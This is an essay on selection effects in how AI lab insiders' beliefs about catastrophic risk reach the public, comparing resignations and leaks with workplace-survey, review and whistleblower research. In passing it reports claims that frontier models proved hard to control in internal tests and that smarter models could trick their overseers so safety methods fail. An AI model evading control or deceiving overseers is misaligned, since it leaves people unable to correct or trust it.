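# What AI Lab Insiders Believe About Catastrophic Risk: Selection Effects in Departures and Leaks

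## What is being estimated and how filtering distorts it

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, develop the most capable general AI models. Some staff at these AI labs believe the technology could cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction, a permanent loss of human control, or harm on a comparable scale. Outsiders have good reason to want to know how many staff believe this and how likely they think a catastrophe is, because staff use models months before the public does, know which safety tests went badly, and hear what executives say privately.

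Most of what the public knows about these private beliefs comes from people who resigned, leaked, talked to journalists or signed letters. A reader who treats these people as representative of the staff will overestimate how worried the staff are if worried employees do these things more readily than calm ones, and underestimate it if fear or loyalty keeps worried employees quiet. Statisticians call this distortion a selection effect.

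In September 2026, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of catastrophe, at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. People in the field call this estimate "p(doom)". Two months later, Mills (2026) wrote in *Scoop*, also for Axios, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Mills had more than two dozen sources, and at least some of the people who described the debates work outside the two companies, which employ thousands. Whether two dozen people can represent "many employees" depends on what everyone else there thinks and on why the sources talked to a reporter.

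### Risk belief, judgement of the employer, and policy

Stories about worried insiders usually mix three things: a belief about how likely an AI catastrophe is, by when, and how it would happen; a judgement that their employer behaves badly; and a policy preference, such as wanting the whole industry to slow down.

All of them appear in Mills's story. Sources said the strongest models had proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, which bears on the risk. Employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, which is a complaint about management. Some wanted the companies to stop training new models, while others thought the control problem could be fixed. Nobody outside Axios can tell how many of the two dozen held each view, or whether the same people distrusted their executives and wanted training to stop.

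An insider can rate the danger very high and still view their employer fairly kindly. At Anthropic, Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. In September 2026 Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and in the same post expressed the belief that Anthropic was "trying its best". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported the post alongside the resignation of Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher Hubinger was replying to. Coxon wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Yet even Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) of having seen no case in which Anthropic compromised safety to outlast its competitors, but worried about what pressure to race would do later.

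The reverse combination is common among whistleblowers, who may judge an employer harshly without having any p(doom) at all. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin organisation that supports people who report problems at AI companies, has documented 22 cases from AI and big technology firms, many of which have nothing to do with extinction. In one, insiders revealed a Meta document that permitted chatbots to engage minors in romantic conversation. In another, annotation workers at xAI reported that its chatbot Grok had produced child sexual abuse material.

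Policy preferences are also a poor guide to insiders' risk estimates. An engineer may think the danger is grave and still oppose a pause, perhaps because a less careful rival would take the lead, or because an early pause would use up political will needed for a later one. A colleague may put the risk in the coming decades close to zero and still favour a ban on the most dangerous kind of system, because even a small chance of extinction is a lot to accept. By Nolan's count, more than 1,300 lab employees signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development. Their signatures are good evidence that they want such tools, but inferring their risk estimates takes a further argument.

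Even plain questions about probability can get inconsistent answers. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. When the question named humanity's loss of control over advanced AI as the cause, the figure was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the narrower question should have drawn the lower number. An insider's "10%" is a rough expression of serious concern and is too imprecise to treat as a measurement.

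### Whose belief, and which average

"People at the AI labs" can mean all employees, including recruiters, lawyers and salespeople, or only the researchers, the much smaller group who work on safety, or the executives. Much of the public testimony comes from safety staff. Many of them took the job because they were already worried about the danger, so their views are a weak guide to what other employees think. Hubinger works on safety, as does Samuel Marks, another Anthropic team leader, who wrote in the same week that more senior employees are more concerned. If Marks is right, the leaders' views would overstate how worried the rest of the staff are.

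Executives have put their views on record more than anyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, collects several of their statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the odds of a civilisation-wide disaster at between 10% and 25%, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Coxon's claim that executives sound calmer in the press than in private, but also mentions critics who think the companies play up the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals. The executives may therefore be understating or overstating their fear, and a reader can't tell which from the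 public quotations alone.

Lab researchers also differ from AI researchers elsewhere. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, asked both groups about AI systems that could take over AI research and speed up their own improvement. Every participant from a frontier company had engaged with the idea and said it was regularly discussed internally. Academics had often given it little thought, and one doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers think about it at all. A survey of the whole field is therefore not a reliable substitute for a survey of the labs.

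The median is the estimate of the typical employee, the one in the middle, with half the staff more worried and half less. The mean, which most people call the average, responds strongly to extreme answers. If nine people say 5% and one says 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a similar gap in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which 1,321 respondents gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for extinction or a similar outcome. On a related question in 2023, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad result. A journalist could truthfully write that the typical researcher says 5%, that researchers say 16% on average, or that more than a third see a risk of at least 10%, and each version would give readers a quite different impression of the profession.

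An average also depends on who answers and how the question is worded. The same study surveyed attendees at a public event at Harvard University. They were told to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and they chose from seven ranges, whereas the 2023 survey took free answers. Even with identical wording, the attendees would not have been a representative sample of AI researchers or of Americans, because they had chosen to come to the event. People who phone a reporter about AI risk are self-selected in a somewhat similar way.

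### The chain of filters

Of all the people who might work at an AI lab, only some have their beliefs reported in a newspaper. They pass through a series of filters, each of which lets some people through more easily than others. Most of these filters can skew the reported beliefs in either direction.

Filtering begins with the decision to apply. People who think building such systems is reckless mostly stay away, which lowers the level of worry inside the labs. Others apply because they are worried and want careful people involved, which raises it, especially at Anthropic, which has a reputation for caution. Many engineers presumably want an interesting, well-paid job and have no settled view. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Newport guesses that a Silicon Valley ideology of technological salvation, in which superintelligence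 will either heal the world or destroy it, shaped Altman, Amodei and many of their employees. If that guess is right, employees brought much of their fear with them when they joined, and even a perfect poll of them would partly measure who wanted to work there.

Hiring is the next filter. A manager hiring for a safety team may look for concern about catastrophe, while managers elsewhere may avoid candidates who seem likely to obstruct a launch, perhaps citing "culture fit" and without thinking about p(doom) at all. A lab that doubles its staff in a year also has to recruit heavily from ordinary technology companies, and these recruits may never have taken part in the debates that preoccupied its founders.

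Some of the people hired later leave. Suppose a lab has 100 employees, 20 of them worried, and ten of the worried employees resign. The worried share of those who remain falls from 20% to about 11%, though nobody has changed their mind. This is usually called evaporative cooling. The news that month would be about ten alarmed resignations, even though a smaller share of the lab's staff would be worried than before.

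But many worried people stay. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports Coxon's account that researchers see the hazards clearly but continue because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Others hope to steer the company from inside. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argued that departures are informative because people give up so much by leaving. According to the essay, OpenAI had the best systems to study, first-rate colleagues and immense resources, so the departures of Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe were a warning. This is a good argument about those three, but it also implies that someone with the same fears and slightly more hope would have stayed, and outsiders would have counted that person as unworried.

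Speaking publicly about a lab is harder than leaving it. Kokotajlo declined to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, and by AIWI's account put about $2 million of equity at risk, 85% of his family's net worth. AIWI also cites a claim that such agreements had bound more than 500 former OpenAI employees, of whom only five had publicly confirmed their release. The Information reports that OpenAI has since dropped the rule that tied equity to the agreement. Leak detection is a newer deterrent. According to AIWI, insiders disclosed in February 2026 that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents, and used it to work out which employees had seen the information in leaked news stories. Ordinary concerns also discourage people from speaking, such as liking their colleagues and wanting to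 keep the company's permission to give interviews.

The law encourages only some kinds of speech. According to the law firm Debevoise's guide *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a whistleblower whose information leads American securities regulators to a successful enforcement action can collect 10–30% of the money recovered when sanctions exceed $1 million. This gives employees a financial reason to report evidence that a company misled its investors, but not to report a belief that there is a one-in-five chance that everyone dies.

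All of this hides worry, but calm views also tend to go unreported. An engineer who puts the risk at one in a thousand has no reason to resign over it, contact a journalist or organise a letter, and a public post saying that everything seems fine would look like public relations. Norms about speaking also differ between workplaces. In the interview study, one participant said academics feared losing funding if they raised the subject of self-improving AI, while a lab employee said that leaders raised it themselves and encouraged staff to think about it. More sceptical participants pointed out that labs answer to investors and have an incentive to exaggerate what their systems can do.

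Reporters and editors apply the last filter when they decide whom to quote. They treat a scientist's fear of extinction as news and rarely cover scientists who don't have that fear. Public attention to those who are afraid is also erratic. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a founder of modern AI research, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risk, and OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever resigned a year later. As Fortune (2026) observed, neither departure had quite the public effect of the resignation of the far less famous Coxon. Fatigue can suppress warnings altogether. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, written in June 2024 about an open letter from current and former lab employees, complained that the AI safety argument had begun to feel "a bit tedious".

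Reporters can also create an impression of worry from very little evidence. In February 2026, CNN (2026) covered several departures together. Mrinank Sharma wrote, on leaving Anthropic, that he had seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, but he gave no reason for leaving. Two co-founders of xAI had announced only that they were leaving. A reader who skims a story like that may count all three as people frightened of AI.

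### The speaking ratio

A little algebra shows what this chain does to the evidence. Suppose a lab has *N* employees and a share *p* of them is worried. Each calm employee has some small chance *s* of reaching the public, and each worried employee has a chance *r* times as large. On average the public then hears from *N* × *p* × *r* × *s* worried people and from *N* × (1 − *p*) × *s* calm ones. Divide the worried voices by the total, and *N* and *s* cancel:

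worried share among those heard = *pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*)

The speaking ratio is *r*. If worried and calm employees spoke equally readily, *r* would equal 1, the formula would return *p*, and the employees heard in the news would be a fair sample, but there is no good reason to expect this.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose *r* is 75, meaning that a worried employee is 75 times more likely than a calm one to reach the public. Modest filters can multiply to a ratio this large. If a worried employee is five times more likely than a calm one to contact a reporter, three times more likely to go through with the interview, and five times more likely to end up in the story, the product is 75. Suppose also that the lab has 5,000 employees, and that a worried one has a 1.5% chance of reaching the public, compared with 0.02% for a calm one.

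| Worried share of staff (*p*) | Worried voices expected | Calm voices expected | Worried share of voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.75 | 0.95 | about 80% |
| 20% | 15 | 0.8 | about 95% |
| 50% | 37.5 | 0.5 | about 99% |

From the top row to the bottom, the worried share of staff grows tenfold, to half the company, but the mix of worried and calm voices barely changes. A reporter with 24 sources drawn this way would expect about five calm ones at the first lab, one at the second and probably none at the third. With so few sources, chance could easily hide even those differences.

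Suppose 95% of the insiders who speak are worried. If the speaking ratio *r* is 10, the formula implies that about 66% of all staff are worried; if it is 300, about 6% are. Anyone who concludes from "nearly every insider who talks is alarmed" that "nearly every insider is alarmed" is assuming that *r* is close to 1, usually without noticing. The ratio can also fall below 1. If retaliation is so likely that worried employees are only a fifth as likely to speak as calm ones, and half the staff is worried, only one in six of those who speak will express worry.

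The column of worried voices is more useful because it rises in proportion to *p*, from about 4 to 15 to about 38. The number of worried voices relative to staff size can therefore be used to estimate *p* if one knows how likely a worried person is to speak. At a lab of 5,000, fifteen worried voices imply that 20% of the staff is worried if each worried employee has a 1.5% chance of speaking. They imply 2% if the chance is 15%, and 60% if it is 0.5%. Outsiders seldom know which of these chances is closest to the truth, and without some idea of it an analyst can do little more than give the lowest and highest values that *p* could take.

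Counting is harder than the table suggests, for two reasons. One employee may sign a letter, brief a reporter anonymously and resign publicly a month later, and so be counted as three people. The chance that an employee speaks out also changes over time. AIWI found sixteen anonymous disclosures between March 2025 and February 2026, compared with six named cases over many years. A count like this could rise because more people became concerned or because sending a journalist an anonymous message came to seem safer.

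### Testimony and opinion

Selection effects make it unreliable to infer what silent insiders believe from what others say, but they have no bearing on whether those who speak are right.

AIWI's list includes the claim that OpenAI cut the time for safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days, and ran the tests on earlier versions than the ones it released. This is testimony about a fact, which calendars, emails and test records could confirm or refute. If they confirm it, the claim is true even if every other employee was happy with the schedule. The witness may hold a grudge or be unusually anxious, which is a reason to look for the records, but neither matters once someone has found them.

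One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully" and that many current safety methods would then fail. A critic has to say what is wrong with that reasoning, and pointing out that the researcher belongs to an alarmed minority does not do so. Part of Newport's essay does make technical claims that can be disputed. Newport argues that the real hazard is a narrow class of software agents that have hacking tools, few safety checks, no guardrails and days of unsupervised running time. He denies that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, and thinks the labs could stop building the dangerous kind at almost no commercial cost. The remark about a salvation ideology is a claim about why insiders became afraid, and it doesn't show that they are wrong, because people can acquire a true belief for a bad reason.

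Insiders sometimes offer neither a checkable fact nor a complete argument, only a judgement based on things outsiders cannot see. Axios's editors thought it reckless to ignore people who work with unreleased models, but in the same newsletter they called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". Both remarks are fair, and selection does some harm in these cases. If a hundred competent researchers have seen the same internal results and their estimates scatter widely around 5%, but only the most alarmed of them speaks, the public may hear 40%. That researcher is sincere and well informed, so an outsider who knew about the other 99 would give the figure some weight, but much less than if the speaker had been chosen at random.

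Counts of factual claims need similar care. OpenAI accounts for six of AIWI's sixteen anonymous cases and xAI for five. Even if every case is accurate, these counts don't show that the two labs behave worse than the rest, because their employees may be more willing to talk or reporters may have better contacts there. AIWI also looked at more than 70 cases before choosing the 22 it published.

### A vocal few or the visible part of many

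Observers who accept everything above still disagree about what the insiders' statements mean. Platformer predicted that readers would see in the June 2024 letter whatever they already thought of the AI safety movement, and that description also fits later episodes well.

Contentment at work does not show how likely lab employees think a catastrophe is. Some hold that the dissenters are an unrepresentative few, and Platformer leaned that way about OpenAI, where "most employees seem content" and a small number of conscientious objectors had begun to talk. Employees' behaviour is consistent with that view. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, the vast majority of the staff threatened to quit unless he came back, and jobs at the company remained in great demand. Thousands of people at the labs could have resigned in protest or called a journalist, and almost none have. But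 Altman's return also protected equity that Platformer thought would be worth millions to employees, so the threat to quit shows very little about what they expected AI to do to the world.

Others think the dissenters are the visible part of a much larger group. They can cite the agreements, the equity and the search for leakers, all of which would silence people who share the leavers' views. Axios's reporters wrote that over months of conversations with dozens of insiders they had heard people grow increasingly spooked. Hubinger and Marks still worked at Anthropic when they backed Coxon's claims about extinction, which shows at least that such fears are not limited to people who are leaving. But no evidence could count against this reading if a resignation proves that staff are afraid and silence proves that the company has gagged them. The reading also fits some labs worse than others,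 since a lab where two team leaders can publicly discuss human extinction under their own names is not suppressing that opinion very effectively.

In the example of the invented lab, where fifteen worried employees spoke up, people disagree about how likely a worried employee is to speak. Those who see a vocal few think the chance is high, so the fifteen are a large share of the worried employees, while those who see a silent many think it is tiny. Agreeing on what counts as worried would settle some of this disagreement. If it means being alarmed enough to quit, the worried are probably few, since most such people would already have left. If it means putting the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more, half of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey would qualify, and most of them presumably stayed in their jobs.

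## Who leaves, complains or stays silent in other organisations

Nobody has measured the speaking ratio at an AI lab. In other organisations, researchers have sometimes observed both the people who spoke and those who kept quiet. Their results give some idea of how large the distortion can be and in which direction.

### Hirschman and Schneider

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Someone who thinks their organisation is getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or stay and protest, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave and so more inclined to protest. When leaving is easy, an organisation can lose its best critics. For example, when a state school declines, the parents who care most about education, and who would have fought hardest to improve the school, are often the first to move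 their children to private schools. Later researchers added neglect, according to HRM Online, a publication for personnel managers. Neglectful employees are unhappy, but instead of leaving or complaining they stop trying.

Hirschman thought the choice looked different when an organisation's failures also hurt people outside it. An official who opposes a war cannot escape it by resigning, and may stay on believing that things would be worse without them. Hirschman distrusted this reasoning because anyone who would rather keep their job can use it. An employee who fears that AI will kill everyone is in a similar position, since quitting the lab does not take them out of danger. Coxon describes colleagues who carry on because a competitor would otherwise move faster. This is roughly what Hirschman would have expected, and the same distrust applies to their reasoning.

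In *The People Make the Place* (1987), the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that people apply to organisations whose goals they share, that organisations hire applicants who seem to fit, and that those who turn out to fit badly leave. Over the years, the workforce becomes more alike. Evaporative cooling involves only the third step, the departure of people who fit badly.

Schneider's model predicts less variety of opinion, but not which way the average moves. The misfit may be an engineer who finds the fear of AI silly at a lab whose founders felt it, or someone who keeps asking for another month of safety tests at a lab that prides itself on launching products quickly. Neither theory estimates how much the leavers differ from the stayers.

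### Employer reviews

Glassdoor is a website where people rate their employers from one to five stars. Most reviewers volunteer, but the site also has a "give-to-get" rule that requires new visitors who have looked at three items to contribute something before seeing more. The rule leads some people to write reviews they would not otherwise have written. *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Reviews* (Marinescu, Klein and colleagues, 2018) compared voluntary reviews with those prompted by the rule, using 188,623 reviews that Americans wrote about their current employers between 2013 and 2016.

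Volunteers gave more extreme ratings in both directions, with 8.3% giving one star, compared with 6.4% of prompted reviewers, and 30.9% giving five, compared with 26.2%. If the prompted reviews are close to what employees in general think, these figures give something like a speaking ratio. An employee with a one-star opinion was about 1.4 times as likely to volunteer it as an employee with a middling one, and an employee with a five-star opinion was about 1.3 times as likely. The extra one-star and five-star ratings nearly cancelled out, and after adjusting for age, education and similar differences, Marinescu and colleagues found that the average volunteered rating was only 0.035 stars higher than the average prompted one.

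That distortion is tiny compared with the ratio of 75 in the invented lab example, but writing an anonymous review takes a few minutes and carries little risk. The prompted reviewers are not a representative sample of employees either, because they had chosen to visit a website about employers and could satisfy the rule by reporting a salary instead.

The same researchers ran an experiment with 639 employed Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Some participants had to rate their main employer or lose their 20-cent fee, and none of them dropped out. Others could decline and still collect the money. Among those given a choice and no further incentive, about two-thirds gave a rating. Their ratings averaged 0.57 stars lower than those of the people who had to answer, so self-selection skewed the ratings only towards complaint.

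That gap is implausibly large. The experiment compared 54 people who had to answer with the 36 who chose to answer out of another 54. For selection alone to produce the gap, the 18 who declined would have needed an average opinion of about 5.2 stars on a five-star scale. Some of the gap must therefore be due to chance in who was assigned to which group. The experiment is decent evidence that contented employees are more likely to pass up the chance to comment, but it does not reliably show how much more likely.

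Marinescu and colleagues also tried to shrink the gap between chosen and compulsory ratings. A 15-cent bonus raised participation to 84%, and a reminder that reviews help other people raised it to 82%. In both cases, the gap was no longer statistically significant, although the groups were again so small that the study could have missed a moderate bias.

Glassdoor's volunteers were slightly too positive and Mechanical Turk's too negative. The researchers suggest this is because employers encourage happy staff to post on Glassdoor, which they cannot do in an experiment. *Incentives can reduce bias in online employer reviews*, a later version of the paper by Marinescu, Klein and colleagues, adds a follow-up survey of 101 people, who correctly expected people with very good or very bad experiences to post more often than people with moderate ones. Knowing this does not tell a reader whether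 a particular employer's rating is too high or too low. People outside AI labs may likewise know that what they hear is filtered in similar ways and still be unable to correct for it.

Customer reviews show a similar pattern to voluntary Glassdoor reviews. *More Reviews May Not Help* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2021) reports a randomised experiment in which Airbnb offered guests a coupon for reviewing properties that had no reviews yet. The extra reviews tended to be more negative than the ones guests wrote unprompted, so the unprompted reviews had been too favourable.

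Employers can punish employees for voicing bad opinions, which gives employees a reason to keep quiet that hotel guests mostly lack. Sockin and Sojourner (2020), in *What's the Inside Scoop?*, looked for signs of this fear in Glassdoor reviews. Reviewers were more likely to withhold their job title or location when they wrote something negative, when they still worked for the firm, and when the firm was small enough for a manager to guess who had written the review. The pattern held even among reviews by the same person. This is evidence of fear among people who did write reviews, and an unknown number of others presumably wrote nothing.

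Part of that silence became measurable when California, New Jersey and Illinois restricted employers' use of non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements to conceal illegal conduct at work. *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026) examined how Glassdoor reviews changed afterwards. According to the Upjohn Institute's summary of the study, *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), the average employer's rating fell by about 6% and mentions of harassment rose by 24%. Reviewers wrote about 8% more in the section for drawbacks and the same amount in the section for advantages. They also became less likely to hide who they were.

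Most of the drop came at firms that already had low ratings, so the agreements had been protecting the worst-rated employers most. A 6% drop is roughly a fifth of a star, since ratings average about 3.6 stars. Some employers in those states presumably had no such agreements, so the effect on people who had signed one was probably larger than the average.

This is the closest parallel to OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements. Lifting the restrictions made ratings noticeably worse, which supports the view that such contracts hide real discontent. But it did not turn well-liked employers into hated ones, so it gives less support to the idea that the contracts hide a workforce completely different from the one outsiders see.

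### Staff who ignore the company survey

A company can survey all its staff, but many will not answer. If those who answer think differently from those who don't, the results suffer from nonresponse bias. It is hard to find out what people think when they have declined to say, and Spitzmüller and Glenn (2006), in *Organizational Survey Response*, discuss several ways around this. Researchers can look up non-respondents in existing records, follow up with them, or compare prompt answers with late ones, on the theory that late responders resemble people who never respond. In another method, population profiling, researchers start with information about a whole group and then check which of its members answer a later survey.

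*Employee attitude surveys* (Rogelberg, Luong and colleagues) studied 194 employees from a wide variety of organisations and compared those who would refuse a company survey with those who would comply. The refusers were less committed to their organisation, less satisfied with their jobs and supervisors, and more inclined to quit, so a survey that misses them makes the workforce look happier than it is.

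Most people who don't answer a survey, however, are simply busy or on holiday, or they forget. Rogelberg and colleagues separated these people from deliberate refusers in a 2003 study of 405 people, *Profiling Active and Passive Nonrespondents to an Organizational Survey*. The deliberate refusers, about 15%, were less satisfied than respondents with the organisation that had sent the survey. Those who had not got round to answering were about as satisfied as respondents. Thompson and Surface (2007), in *Employee Surveys Administered Online*, a field study of military and civilian workers, also found that people who did and did not complete an online workplace survey held similar attitudes overall.

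A few refusals have a limited effect on a survey's accuracy. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 600 answer a survey, 340 forget and 60 refuse. If 20% of those who answer and 20% of those who forget are unhappy, only the refusers can make the survey's figure wrong. Even if all the refusers are unhappy, the true figure is just under 25%. The error would grow quickly if refusal became common, as it might at a lab whose employees believed that management could trace their answers. OpenAI staff have some reason to wonder whether theirs could be traced, given AIWI's account of the company searching internal messages for leakers.

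Employees who refuse to answer a company survey hide discontent from their employer, whereas in the Mechanical Turk experiment, letting people choose whether to respond exaggerated it. These findings are compatible because an employee who distrusts management may well throw away the company's questionnaire and complain to strangers. A lab's internal survey could then understate discontent among its staff while a journalist's sources overstate it.

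### What leavers say on the way out

People who resign are a selected group, and they may also be selective about the reasons they give. *A Study of Exit Interviews* (Zarandona and Camuso, 1985) compared the reasons employees gave their employer in exit interviews with the reasons the same people gave 18 months later. In the figures usually quoted from the study, 38% blamed pay and benefits when they left and 4% blamed their supervisors. At the follow-up, 12% blamed pay and 24% blamed supervisors.

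If the later answers are the honest ones, leavers had withheld five out of six complaints about supervisors in their exit interviews. *Discussion Willingness in the Exit Interview* (Giacalone, 1988) reports that an earlier study by Hinrichs (1971) similarly found no significant correlation between the reasons managers recorded in exit interviews and those leavers later gave in a postal questionnaire.

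Leavers may give a bland reason, such as a better-paid job, because they need a reference, fear retaliation, want to spare former colleagues or see nothing to gain from being frank. Giacalone tested whether candour also depends on who is asking. Ninety-nine workers imagined that they had resigned, and each adopted a good or bad opinion of the company and of the personnel manager conducting the interview. They then rated how fully they would discuss various topics, on a scale from one to five. On job stress, those who liked the manager averaged 3.9 and those who disliked the manager averaged 2.9. The gaps were smaller for working conditions, senior management and the immediate supervisor. Opinion of the company made little difference on most topics. The participants were role-playing, and Giacalone warned that real leavers might behave differently.

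This suggests that a polite farewell post from someone leaving an AI lab is weak evidence that they left content, and that they may tell a trusted reporter things they did not tell the company. But a later explanation is not necessarily more accurate than an earlier one. In 18 months people forget, hear other leavers' stories and settle on an account that makes sense of what they did. A researcher who left partly for a better job and partly out of unease may remember mainly the unease once newspapers are covering AI risk heavily.

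### From seeing wrongdoing to exposing it

The best figures on silence come from the American civil service. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, an agency that hears federal employees' appeals, has asked random samples of those employees whether they personally saw illegal or wasteful activity in the past year, and whom they told. These surveys include witnesses who told no one, whom a list of whistleblowers leaves out. The Board's *Blowing The Whistle* (2011) reports that 17.7% of respondents in 1992 and 11.1% in 2010 had seen such activity. The table shows what those witnesses did. They could name more than one person they had told.

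| What the witness did | 1992 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Did not report it | 39.8% | 35.0% |
| Told a co-worker | 37.1% | 35.9% |
| Told their immediate supervisor | 35.9% | 33.4% |
| Told the agency's inspector general | 5.6% | 5.1% |
| Told Congress or its staff | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Told the news media | 0.2% | 0.6% |

More than a third of witnesses reported nothing. Most of the rest spoke to people nearby, and almost nobody called a journalist. The surveys had about 13,400 respondents in 1992 and 42,000 in 2010, so the last row represents about five people in the earlier survey and 28 in the later one. Those numbers are too small to show that going to the press became more common, and even in 2010 only about one witness in 170 did so.

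The earlier example of a lab with 5,000 employees assumed that each worried employee had a 1.5% chance of reaching the public. If the rate were 0.6%, as it was for civil servants, the same fifteen employees speaking publicly would imply 2,500 worried employees, half the company. The comparison is rough, and the true rate at a lab could well be higher, because the largest category of wrongdoing that civil servants saw was waste in a badly managed programme, which few newspapers would report. Under 5% of witnesses in either year said that the most serious thing they had seen was a danger to public health or safety.

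Fear of punishment had some basis. Among people identified as the source of a report, 37% in 1992 and 36% in 2010 said they had suffered reprisals or threats. But when the Board asked employees in 2010 what would matter in deciding whether to report something, 97% picked danger to people's lives and only 16% picked a cash award. The question was hypothetical, and few people like to admit that money would sway them.

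Evidence from actual cases makes money look more important. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read roughly 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed each one. They applied "first" strictly, crediting the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* for Enron rather than Sherron Watkins, who is famous as its whistleblower. After they excluded cases that companies uncovered through their own internal governance, 152 remained.

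Employees exposed 17% of these cases, more than any other group. The news media and industry regulators exposed 13% each, auditors about 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main regulator of the stock market, 7%. The share for employees may be too low, because a reporter or investor credited with exposing a case could have had a secret tip from an insider.

Employees exposed 41% of the frauds at healthcare companies and 14% elsewhere, a gap that held when Dyck and colleagues allowed for other differences. Much of the healthcare industry's revenue comes from the government, and an American law gives people who reveal fraud against the government 15–30% of the money it recovers. The average reward in the successful cases they studied was $46.7 million, so rewards probably do change who speaks. They found no sign that the protection against retaliation that Congress introduced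 in 2002 brought more employees forward.

Employees who speak out without a reward often suffer for it. In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the employee did not come forward by name. Of those who did, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Dyck and colleagues point out that these figures understate the deterrent, because everyone in their data decided that speaking was worth it. People who expected worse kept quiet, so they do not appear in the data.

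The study shows who exposed the frauds that came to light, but because of that gap it cannot show what share of the employees who knew about a fraud said anything. In later work, the same researchers tried to estimate how much fraud goes undetected.

Reporters also tended to expose larger frauds. When Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to frauds with larger settlements and fines, the media's share rose from 13% to 24%, and no other group gained nearly as much. Journalists who broke a fraud story were more likely to move to a better job than comparable colleagues at the same publication. Reporters therefore have a career reason to pursue the most dramatic claims.

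### From grievances to forecasts

These studies concern pay, managers and misconduct that someone has already seen. A belief about what AI may do in ten years differs from all of these in some ways that make it harder to voice and others that make it easier.

Dissatisfaction is a poor measure of worry about AI, as Hubinger's praise for Anthropic shows. If the two are unrelated among lab staff, the share of worried people will stay the same when dissatisfied people leave. If worried people also tend to be dissatisfied, because they think management ignores them, that share will fall. A lab could check whether the two are related by asking staff about both in one survey.

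A witness to fraud can also point to evidence such as an invoice, while someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% has nothing comparable to show and thinks catastrophe is unlikely. Such a person may doubt their own judgement or assume that colleagues have already heard the concern. American law makes a similar distinction. It protects federal employees who reveal a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", which may not cover a guess about the next decade, however alarming.

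On the other hand, forecasts can be safer to share than accusations. An engineer can tell colleagues that AI might kill everyone without accusing any of them of wrongdoing, and executives at some labs have said the same. Journalists also seek out AI researchers more than they seek out clerks with evidence of a wasteful contract. And if the civil servants' answers about saving lives were even partly sincere, people who think billions of lives are at stake should feel more pressure to speak than most of the witnesses in the Board's surveys did.

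The wrongdoing studies have a more basic limitation as evidence about the speaking ratio, because they have no calm group for comparison. They count people who saw wrongdoing and kept quiet, but employees who saw none had nothing to report. Only the studies of reviews and surveys also observe contented people. Those studies found mostly modest distortions, but in settings where speaking meant ticking a box or choosing a star rating, a much smaller step than resigning or calling a reporter.

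## Departures from AI labs and what the leavers said

Only a small share of people who leave AI labs resign over safety. Most leavers take another job, often at a rival lab, and few outsiders hear about it. Those who have publicly explained why they left have raised a wide range of complaints, only some of them about catastrophic risk.

### How many people leave

The best public figures on staff turnover come from two companies that track careers. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, ranked Anthropic first among the labs at keeping recent hires, and Fortune (2025) reported SignalFire's figures for several rivals. Zeki Data, a British firm, compared how many people joined and left research and advanced engineering jobs. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports Zeki's results, which cover 20,900 people at ten companies.

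| Lab | Retention of staff hired in the previous two years (SignalFire) | Arrivals per departure, research staff (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research staff since 2022 (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 | – |

DeepMind's ratio is for the third quarter of 2026 and the others are for 2025. As recently as 2023, DeepMind had about 12 arrivals for each departure.

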